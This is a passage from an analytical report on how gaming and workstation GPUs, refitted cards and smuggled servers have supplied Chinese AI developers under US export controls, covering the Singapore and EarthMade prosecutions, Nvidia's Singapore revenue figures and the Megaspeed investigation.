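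A single card can train a model too large for its own memory if the software keeps most of the data in the computer's main memory. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 14-billion-weight model on one RTX 4090 at 2,000 tokens a second. *MegaTrain* (2026) reports training a model of that size on an older RTX 3090, at 30 trillion operations a second.

Luo and colleagues went furthest in training from scratch. They trained Puro-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days, using first 24 RTX 5090s and then 96. It performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. The team changed the software so the cards could communicate faster than the standard driver allows, but the median speed per card still dropped from 238 trillion operations a second to 192 on the larger cluster.

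They put the computing cost at $6,900, using a rate of $0.31 per card-hour that spreads their own hardware and electricity costs over five years. They calculate that a 5090 provides 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200 rented at $4 an hour, but this compares an owner's costs with a market rent. At the rents Jiang and colleagues used, about $0.89 an hour for a 5090 and $2.69 for an H100, the H100 provides over 50% more 16-bit computing per dollar. The cards may be a bargain for an organisation that buys them and keeps them busy for years, but not necessarily for one that rents.

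### Refitted cards

Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards to make them more useful for AI. The standard RTX 4090 has memory chips on only one side of its circuit board. Workshops move the processor to a new board with room for memory on both sides, which doubles the capacity from 24 to 48 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware reported that an upgrade kit costs about $142, not including the processor. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops that salvage processors from dead boards and add memory.

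The workshops often change the cooler too. A gaming card can take up three or four slots and blows hot air around inside the case. TweakTown described workshops fitting a two-slot "blower" instead, which pushes the air out through the end of the card so that several cards can sit side by side in a server. OC3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D* reported that Chinese cloud servers use 48-gigabyte versions of the 4090 D and 32-gigabyte versions of the RTX 4080 Super.

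A card refitted with 48 gigabytes of memory can hold a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, which takes up 35 gigabytes and would otherwise need two cards. The refit does not make the processor faster, and each pair of memory chips shares one channel, so the bandwidth stays at 1,008 gigabytes a second. This limits such a model to 29 tokens a second. The links between cards are no faster either, so a refit helps inference and fine-tuning much more than large-scale training.

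### Power, reliability and Nvidia's licence

Gaming cards use a lot of electricity for the work they do. Matching one H100's 16-bit speed takes almost five 5090s, which together draw about 2,700 watts at full load, compared with the H100's 700. The disadvantage can be just as large in inference. Holding Kimi K3 takes 44 5090s, which would draw up to 25 kilowatts, or 15 H20s, which would draw 6 kilowatts based on the 400-watt rating in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

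There is less evidence on reliability. A long training run can stop when a single card fails, so the risk of interruption grows with the number of cards. Nvidia gives the RTX Pro 6000 error-correcting memory, which repairs bits that flip by accident, but does not list this feature among the 5090's main specifications. Puro-2B shows that 96 gaming cards can complete a training phase of about a week. In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, the professional L40S cards achieved a smaller share of their theoretical speed than the 4090s, apparently because they reached their heat or power limits.

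Nvidia also discourages data-centre use by contract. Under its driver licence, software for its GeForce gaming cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017), the company added the restriction in December 2017, with an exception for blockchain processing. The clause names only GeForce and Titan products, so it does not cover workstation cards such as the Pro 5500. Because the licence is a private contract, breaking it is not in itself an export violation.

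Luo and colleagues blame the licence for the lack of a widely available public rental market in 5090s. Yet Knoop and Holtmann rented 5090s through Vast.ai, an online marketplace where owners rent out their cards. The licence probably deters large cloud companies, which depend on good relations with Nvidia, more than it deters small hosts.

### Which jobs the cards can take over

The cards are good substitutes when a model fits on one card or a few and the work divides into independent requests. Such work includes running chatbots and coding assistants built on small and medium-sized models, and producing text in bulk to train other models. The cards can also be used to fine-tune models with up to about 32 billion weights and to do research on small models. They can serve the largest open-weight models, but each user gets slower answers than on an H20, and the operator needs more space and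 electricity.

Training a leading model from scratch is much harder. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold for powerful models at 10^26 operations. At the speed Luo and colleagues achieved, 96 RTX 5090s would need about 170 years to reach that threshold. A hundred thousand cards could reach it in two months if each maintained the same speed, but slow links between them would make that speed very hard to maintain, and the largest run described here used only 96 cards.

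The cards can still contribute indirectly to large-scale training. In reinforcement learning, they can generate the attempts that a model learns from, while data-centre chips update its weights. A company that owns both kinds of chip can also move its customers' requests onto the cards, freeing its H100s or H20s for training.

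## Have these cards reached Chinese AI users, and in what numbers?

Chinese AI companies have probably bought very large numbers of compliant gaming and workstation cards. An October 2026 press report put the figure at more than a million in a single year. A million such cards would amount to at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Restricted cards such as the ordinary RTX 4090 and 5090 have also reached China, but nobody has published a reliable count.

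### The million-card report

The Financial Times, citing industry insiders, reported in October 2026 that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards because they were short of computing power for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, which summarises the report, describes the cards as compliant with US export controls. China's production of AI chips doubled in 2026, but its biggest technology companies still wanted more than domestic makers could supply.

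If the cards were compliant, US rules allowed the sales, so the figure of one million is not evidence for or against smuggling. The figure is plausible but hard to check, because Nvidia's accounts do not separate sales to AI companies from sales to gamers, and many sales go through distributors. An insider who knows one company's orders well may still misjudge the whole market.

Other reports narrow down which models the million could include. It cannot include many RTX Pro 5500s, because Nvidia launched that card only in September 2026 and told customers to expect commercial deliveries from early 2027. The reduced RTX Pro 6000D is also a doubtful candidate. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Chinese companies showed little interest in it in 2025 because they hoped Washington would allow sales of more powerful chips. TweakTown's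 *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* reported that Nvidia had cut its 2025 production plan for the B40, apparently another name for the same card, from 1.5–2 million to 900,000, but a production plan is poor evidence of sales when customers are holding back.

The most likely candidates are therefore the D versions of the gaming cards, the RTX Pro 5000 and slower models. Chinese customs began refusing the RTX 5090 D V2 in May 2026, so most lawful sales of that card probably took place before then.

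### What a million cards amount to

The US rules put a ceiling on the total, whichever models the buyers chose. Compliant cards stay below a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and the H100's is about 15,800:

Each card: 4,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 0.30 H100-equivalents

A million cards: 1,000,000 × 0.30 ≈ 300,000 H100-equivalents

The table shows how much the result depends on the model and the measure. The training column compares 16-bit speeds, which Nvidia limits on its gaming cards. This comparison is based on the assumption that Nvidia does not limit the Pro 5000 in the same way. The last column, on memory bandwidth, is the better guide to inference.

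| A million of this chip | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100s of training speed | H100s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 260,000 | 260,000 | 400,000 |
| RTX 5070 | 125,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| H20, for comparison | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1,190,000 |

A million H20s is a realistic comparison because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about that many in early 2025, roughly a full year's supply, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They received fewer because Washington restricted the H20 that April. A million of the fastest compliant gaming cards would add twice as much TPP as a million H20s but only a third as much memory bandwidth.

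### The orders for the RTX Pro 5500

The evidence on the RTX Pro 5500 is more detailed, but it covers orders rather than deliveries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have together ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total orders from China exceeded six million. Stan writes that the buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference, so the end use is fairly clear.

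Nvidia will not fill most of these orders soon. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive 5–10% of what they requested. Another said Nvidia could make no more than three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gave a much lower share, 1%. The two percentages may be compatible, since Radar Digital's *Nvidia* reports that the 1% covers only about four months of deliveries, up to early 2027.

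| Pro 5500s for China | Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All reported orders | 6,000,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 10% of orders | 600,000 | 180,000 |
| 5% of orders | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| 1% of orders | 60,000 | 18,000 |

The six million figure may also overstate what the companies would buy, because customers who expect a supplier to ration a product have a reason to ask for more than they need. By early December 2026 the card had added almost nothing to China's computing power, because Nvidia had promised only samples for that month.

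The orders lend some support to the million-card report, because companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on workstation cards could well have bought a million cheaper ones while they waited.

### The EarthMade Computer case

Restricted cards are harder to trace, and some of the best evidence about them comes from criminal cases. On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an indictment over servers with US-made graphics processors. The three charges, which prosecutors have yet to prove, are conspiracy to violate export-control law, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

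*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through EarthMade, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about their users and destinations, and re-exported them to China without licences. Two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur. Another alleged conspirator later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

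Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*, reported that both gaming cards come up in the Lui case. But the 5090 went on sale only in January 2025, after the two-year period of the alleged shipments, so its mention is not evidence that Lui shipped any in that period. The 4090 fits the allegations better, since selling it to China required a licence or notification from November 2023.

The prices in the alleged Kuala Lumpur deal suggest much more expensive chips:

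Price per server: $7,600,000 ÷ 27 ≈ $281,000

Eight RTX 4090s at their US launch price: 8 × $1,599 ≈ $12,800

Those 27 machines almost certainly held data-centre chips, because a server with eight gaming cards would cost a small fraction of $281,000, even including the processors, memory and case. Other shipments may have held 4090s, but the $300 million total is not enough to work out how many. Spending all of it on 4090s at the launch price would have bought about 188,000 cards, or 63,000 H100-equivalents, but the real number must be far lower.

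An FBI official alleged in the US Department of Justice announcement that Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government. This allegation concerns who bought the technology and doesn't show whether anyone used gaming cards for AI. The department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* (2025) describes an earlier California case with similar allegations, in which the chips also went to China through Malaysia.

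### What reporters saw in the resale market

Gamers Nexus, a US video channel that reviews computer hardware, published an investigation in August 2025. Its team travelled through Hong Kong, Taipei and several mainland cities, including Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They met middlemen who match buyers with suppliers, and people who use or repair restricted chips. Several people answered a question with the Chinese idiom "open one eye, close one eye", meaning that they looked the other way.

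The investigation also spoke to a Chinese national living in the United States, who described buying graphics cards, removing the processors and shipping them to Chinese companies. One viewer met a smuggler who tested cards on a rig inside a Toyota Prius while driving around the western states. If removing processors is common, trade records of complete graphics cards will miss part of the flow, because a processor without its board and cooler is small and may be shipped under another description.

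This is good first-hand evidence that a supply chain for restricted chips runs from American buyers to Chinese users. It cannot be used to estimate how many chips are involved, because each contact led the team to the next, so they met people who knew one another and were willing to talk. Gamers Nexus values the black market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI chips in general and does not separate gaming cards from data-centre chips.

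Having a restricted chip also doesn't prove smuggling. The team found a professor with a large number of GPUs that the US now controls, who insisted that they were obtained legally. That could easily be true, since shipping an RTX 4090 to China required no licence in the first year after its launch.

The ordinary RTX 5090 exceeded the US limits from the day it went on sale. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes footage of a Chinese workshop with shelves full of them, where workers were refitting the cards for servers. The refit is evidence that the cards were not meant for gamers, who have little reason to want a server cooler. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* also reported restricted 5090s in the country, but only inferred from their large memory that most would go to AI work. The footage suggests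 a trade of at least thousands of cards, and each thousand is equivalent to about 420 H100s.

### Procurement and trade records

Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders, which name products and sometimes prices. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses. The records show a network of 374 companies and institutions, including units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), universities and shell companies. Costello singles out the A100, H100, A800 and H800, all data-centre chips.

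The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which draws on the same research, reports that military units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800, and some of the rest could have been for gaming cards. These figures count requests rather than chips, and a tender shows only what a buyer wanted.

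C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about $30,000 per chip, which is typical of data-centre chips and many times the price of a gaming card. The sellers bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars, so a search for product names alone could miss similar purchases.

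These records are strong evidence about individual buyers, but they are too incomplete to give a national total. Private companies such as ByteDance do not have to publish tenders, and a laboratory that buys a few gaming computers may record them as workstations.

Trade data are also limited, because customs statistics usually put graphics cards in the same category as other computer parts, so researchers have to look for individual shipments. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Even if they had contained only RTX 4090s valued at the launch price, that would be about 8,400 cards, or 2,800 H100-equivalents. The true flow is surely larger than the shipments C4ADS could find, and smugglers may understate the value of their goods.

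### Prices

Prices offer indirect evidence of how the cards are used. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported in April 2025 that versions with 48 gigabytes of memory sold for up to $5,500, more than three times the US launch price of an ordinary 4090. Games do not need that much memory, so AI users were probably paying most of the premium.

According to the same report, the data centres were selling the cards because they had too much capacity, which suggests that demand did not always grow. Compliant gaming cards had certainly reached Chinese data centres by then, but some operators no longer found them worth keeping. Resale also makes the cards harder to count, because a card that moves from one company to another can be recorded as two purchases but adds computing power only once.

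### A large or a small part of the total?

The Decoder reports that about four million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, of which 2.2 million were Nvidia's and 1.65 million came from Chinese companies. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) identifies the research firm IDC as the source of these figures. A million gaming and workstation cards would equal a quarter of the total. However, Nvidia's 2.2 million is more than twice a year's supply of H20s, and Washington restricted the H20 that year, so IDC may already have counted many workstation or gaming cards. Adding the million to the four million could therefore count some cards twice.

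The importance of gaming cards has probably changed over time. They were most likely a small supplement until April 2025, while Chinese companies could still buy the H20, which is much better for inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that chips designed for China made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal. That share of Nvidia's $102 billion revenue from AI computing in the year to January 2025 would be about $15 billion. By comparison, a million RTX 5090 D V2s would cost $2.3 billion at the launch price. The surplus of 4090 Ds also suggests that gaming cards played a small role.

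After Washington restricted the H20, the lawful cards probably supplied a large part of the new computing power that Chinese developers gained for inference. TweakTown reported in 2025 that Chinese AI companies depended largely on the RTX 5090, older data-centre chips and local products, though it gave no shares. This judgement rests heavily on the million-card report. If the insiders overestimated sales threefold, the cards would add at most 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cards have probably always contributed little to training large models because the links between them are slow.

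Present evidence suggests that smuggled gaming cards are a small part of the total. To match a million of the fastest compliant cards, smugglers would have had to bring in about 700,000 ordinary 5090s. The documented cases and sightings account for far fewer, and where the records give some indication of chip type, they usually suggest data-centre chips.

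## Does Nvidia's revenue from Singapore show that chips went to China?

Nvidia's revenue from Singapore does not show that chips went to China. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but that figure is based on where customers had their invoices sent, and nearly all the goods went elsewhere. Some servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and perhaps on to China, and Singapore is prosecuting people over them. The evidence for those shipments comes from police investigations, and Nvidia may not have counted the sales as Singapore revenue.

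### The inference of early 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI tool whose success wiped about $1 trillion off US technology stocks. Many people asked how a Chinese developer had obtained the chips, and Nvidia's revenue from Singapore seemed to explain it. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.7 billion from Singapore in the year to January 2025, second only to the United States ($61.3 billion) and ahead of Taiwan ($20.6 billion) and China ($17.1 billion). Singapore has about six million people and could hardly use so many chips, so they must have gone on to China.

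AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter to Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser. The lawmakers wanted strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China.

The lawmakers had reason to worry about resale through third countries, but the revenue figure was poor evidence of it because the $23.7 billion was the amount invoiced to Singapore, not the value of chips delivered there.

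### Billing location, headquarters and destination

A company can pay for a server in one country, have its headquarters in another and run the server in a third. Until mid-2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing location. It now uses the headquarters of the company that buys directly from it, and no longer reports Singapore separately. Revenue from customers headquartered there is included in "other", so it can't exceed that category's total.

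| Period | Basis | Total revenue ($bn) | Singapore ($bn) | Singapore's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | billing location | 130.5 | 23.7 | 18% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | billing location | 46.7 | about 10.3 | 22% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | headquarters | 46.7 | at most 0.96 | at most 2.1% |
| Year to January 2026 | headquarters | 215.9 | at most 4.3 | at most 2.0% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | headquarters | 96.2 | at most 1.3 | at most 1.3% |

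The annual totals come from Nvidia (2026), and the "other" figure for the year to January 2026 from Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography*.

The quarter to July 2025 is the most useful because Nvidia later recalculated it on the new basis. Nvidia billed about $10.3 billion to Singapore in those three months, but direct customers based in Singapore and all the other countries in the category combined bought less than $1 billion. More than 90% of the Singapore billing was therefore for companies headquartered elsewhere.

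Nvidia says that customers use Singapore for "centralized invoicing", according to a company filing quoted by Wccftech. On the August 2025 earnings call, summarised in *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, its finance chief said that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore came from US customers. If that is right, non-US customers accounted for at most about $100 million of that revenue in the quarter.

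Nvidia's statement is the seller's own account, and it leaves out gaming cards. A "US-based customer" may also be a server maker such as Dell, which resells the chips. The statement is good evidence that the billing was mostly ordinary business, but it does not show where every chip ended up.

The new basis does not show where chips went either. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia attributes $7.9 billion of revenue to customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. Licensed H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Much of the rest of the $7.9 billion may have been lawful gaming and workstation cards, or parts for manufacturers that sell worldwide.

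### How much reached Singapore

On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1% of the company's overall revenue. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), large companies and the government used most of these products, and the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore "did not involve physical shipments into Singapore".

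The minister did not say which period the share covered. Applied to the year to January 2025, it gives:

Most that Singapore received: 1% × $130.5 billion ≈ $1.3 billion

Share of the Singapore billing: 1.3 ÷ 23.7 ≈ 5.5%

This refutes the idea that a fifth of Nvidia's output passed through Singapore, but it does not rule out serious diversion, because $1.3 billion would still buy tens of thousands of data-centre chips. One per cent of Nvidia's revenue is also a growing sum. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone. The minister also spoke of products "sold by Nvidia", which may exclude chips that arrived inside another company's servers.

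### The same invoice, three ways

Suppose an American cloud company runs its purchasing through Singapore so that one office can handle contracts and payments for data centres in many countries. The company orders $30 million of Nvidia equipment for a site in Texas. Nvidia sends the invoice to Singapore and the equipment to Texas. Nobody has hidden anything, but on the old basis Nvidia's Singapore revenue rises by $30 million.

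Now suppose a Singapore reseller places the same order, says it will use the equipment itself, and sends it through Malaysia to a buyer in China. Nvidia's revenue table would look the same. In a third version, the reseller buys finished servers from an American manufacturer whose Texas office has already paid Nvidia for the chips.

| | Cloud company buys from Nvidia | Reseller buys from Nvidia | Reseller buys from a server maker |
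|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sends its invoice to | Singapore | Singapore | Texas |
| User named to the seller | the cloud company | the reseller | the reseller |
| Chips end up in | Texas | China | China |
| Nvidia's Singapore revenue, by billing | $30 million | $30 million | nothing |
| Nvidia's revenue by headquarters | United States | other | United States |

The revenue figure is least reliable in the third version, because the chips reach China through Singapore without adding to that figure. This version is also the closest to what Singapore's prosecutors allege.

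### The Singapore prosecution

The investigation followed an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025 officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three men: Alan Wei, the chief executive of Aperia International; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Aperia International was part of a Singapore group that included an Nvidia partner.

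The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and a colleague falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. It also alleges that Li falsely told Super Micro in November 2023 that his company would keep its servers and lease them to other firms. The alleged false statements began the month the wider US rules of October 2023 came into force.

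Singapore prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the server fraud case involved transactions worth $390 million (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). That equals 0.3% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, so a case of this size is consistent with the official figure of "less than 1%".

The servers are known to have gone from the American suppliers to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that investigators did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. He gave only an assessment that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

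In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer. In July they brought further fraud and money-laundering charges and charged the first companies in the case, three Aperia firms and Luxuriate Your Life. Police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), toward which Wei allegedly put S$38 million from the fraud.

On 13 November 2026, Singapore brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Police say that two companies linked to Shi acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions to between May 2024 and February 2025. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would have held about 7,300 chips. Five people and six companies now face charges, which prosecutors have yet to prove.

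Because of those 41 transactions, prosecutors may be able to prove fraud without tracing any chips to China. If Aperia told Dell that it would use the servers itself and then sold them to another Singapore company, it lied about the end user, regardless of where the servers went next. A conviction therefore would not prove that the chips reached China.

### Why Singapore charges fraud and not export violations

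Singapore has its own export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which follows controls agreed among many countries, including those of the United Nations Security Council. The US made its chip rules alone, and they are not part of Singapore's law. Tan told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them, though it expected companies to take them into account where they applied.

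Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods, and the fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. American sellers ask who will use a server largely because US law holds them responsible for the sale, so punishing false answers indirectly supports the US controls. But a company that resells servers to China may break US law without committing fraud in Singapore if it deceives neither its supplier nor Singapore's customs officers.

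When asked in March 2025 whether Singapore would tighten its laws, Shanmugam said they were adequate but hard to enforce across a chain of several countries. He did not rule out changes. His answer is only partly convincing, because Singapore could make unlicensed re-export of advanced chips a separate offence. Its reluctance makes more sense as a policy choice, since a trading centre that enforced one partner's unilateral rules would find it harder to refuse the next partner.

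The government repeated its position on 12 November 2026 in a statement about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that "Singapore does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The ministry added that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around such controls through fraud.

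Police needed records from Super Micro to check what buyers had declared in Singapore, but the company gave "limited cooperation". Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, and says it has received little information since. This makes it harder to blame the slow progress of the investigations on Singapore alone.

Four days later Washington announced its licence requirement for shipments to Singapore. Two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for local companies (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). On the same day Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore and the US had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

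### What would show diversion

Nvidia's Singapore revenue shows that customers had large purchases billed there, but not who used the chips or where. It also cannot be used to set a minimum or maximum for the number that reached China. Investigators have to trace particular machines to establish that chips were diverted.

Customs records are a natural starting point for tracing the chips. If Malaysian records show 100 servers arriving from Singapore and 100 leaving for Hong Kong a week later, Malaysia was probably not the final destination. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had since left (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). But smugglers can declare servers as other goods, so the absence of recorded exports is weak evidence that no servers left.

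Serial numbers can link a server to a sale. If a server in a Shanghai data centre has the serial number of one sold to a Singapore reseller, it was moved, even if the paperwork lists a different location. Inspectors can also visit the site where the buyer claims to be using the servers and compare the serial numbers there with the seller's list. A missing server may have gone anywhere, but it gives inspectors reason to question the buyer's statement.

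Chinese records can help show where chips ended up. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that an Aperia company bought Dell servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a Shanghai AI firm. This is much closer to evidence of diversion than any revenue figure, although Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai firm acquired the servers.

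Even a detailed record can leave the legal question open. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes central-bank records of equipment that companies had used to raise finance. One entry lists 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and a combined speed of 989,000 trillion operations a second:

Speed per chip: 989,000 trillion ÷ 1,024 ≈ 966 trillion operations a second

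That is within 3% of the 16-bit speed of both the H100 and the H800. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. The records do not show when or how the servers entered China. Serial numbers and the original sales records could show whether anyone broke the US rules.

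## How have restricted servers moved through Southeast Asia?

Restricted servers have mostly moved through Southeast Asia in purchases that looked ordinary. In the cases that prosecutors and journalists describe, a company with an acceptable address buys servers and gives the seller a false or incomplete account of who will use them. It then passes the machines, or access to them, to a Chinese customer. The largest buyer under suspicion is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose affiliates reportedly imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed but had not charged it by late November 2026, and the company denies wrongdoing.

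### An acceptable address

A Chinese company that wants restricted servers needs someone else to order them, because American sellers have to ask who will use them. Until November 2026, a locally owned company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand could receive H100s without a licence. These countries also have growing data-centre industries, so a large order from one of them did not look odd.

Some of the alleged statements to sellers were false. In Singapore's prosecution, for example, the buyers allegedly said they would keep servers that they later resold. An incomplete statement can matter just as much. A buyer may truthfully say that it will own and run the servers but omit that a Chinese company controls it, which could hide a licence requirement under the headquarters test.

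A Chinese customer may receive smuggled servers or rent servers that stay in Southeast Asia. Renting out servers in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally lawful before November 2026, provided the owner did not have a Chinese parent. An outsider can hardly tell from the orders which of these a company is doing, and one company can do both, as press reports allege Megaspeed did.

### Who controlled Megaspeed?

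Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore unit of a Chinese video-game company. It took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner, according to Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. In November 2023, she gave up the post and Swiftdata, a newly founded Singapore company, became Megaspeed's sole owner.

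The Singapore company register lists Megaspeed's shareholder as Swiftdata, a local company whose only director also runs Megaspeed, but it gives little idea of who was behind the two companies. When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, she found an interior design firm that had been there for more than four years and whose co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata. This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because small companies often register at an address they do not occupy, but it is more unusual for the parent of a company with $3 billion in assets.

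Huang seems to have kept a leading role after November 2023. US agents interviewed her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left that August. Singapore's government has described her as a former chief executive, chairwoman and key controller. Singapore's police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

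Who controls Megaspeed matters because of the headquarters test. If its ultimate parent was really a company in China, sellers needed a licence for every restricted chip they delivered to it after mid-November 2023. A Chinese executive alone would not trigger the requirement. US investigators have been examining both the ownership and the suspected smuggling, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

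### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in November 2023, which gave it priority in buying the newest chips. There are three public indications of how much it then bought.

| Measure | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Nvidia's data-centre sales | 2024 | nearly 2%, or about $2.3 billion |
| Megaspeed's total assets | end of 2024 | almost $3 billion |
| Nvidia hardware imported by its affiliates | 2023 to November 2025 | at least $4.6 billion |

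The first figure comes from US senator Tom Cotton's (2025) letter to the commerce secretary, which summarised a New York Times investigation. The dollar value follows from Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Liang reports the other two figures, taking the assets from company filings and the imports from Bloomberg. The figures are compatible because the import total covers a longer period and may include what server makers add to the price of Nvidia's chips.

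Megaspeed received some of its Nvidia hardware indirectly. Cotton's letter describes chips passing through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. Nvidia's sales records might therefore miss part of what Megaspeed received, unless they also include indirect sales.

Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 show that its assets grew almost ninetyfold in a year and its liabilities grew to nearly the same amount. Yet its cash flow statement lists only $844,555 spent on investing activities, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). A company that paid cash for that much equipment would normally record billions there. Megaspeed must have acquired most of it on credit or under leases, or had someone else pay the suppliers.

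Revenue was $294 million. A rough calculation shows how this compares with what the equipment could have earned, using the price of about $35,000 per chip implied by the alleged Kuala Lumpur deal in the EarthMade case and a rent of $2 an hour:

Chips: $3 billion ÷ $35,000 ≈ 86,000

Rent for a full year: 86,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.5 billion

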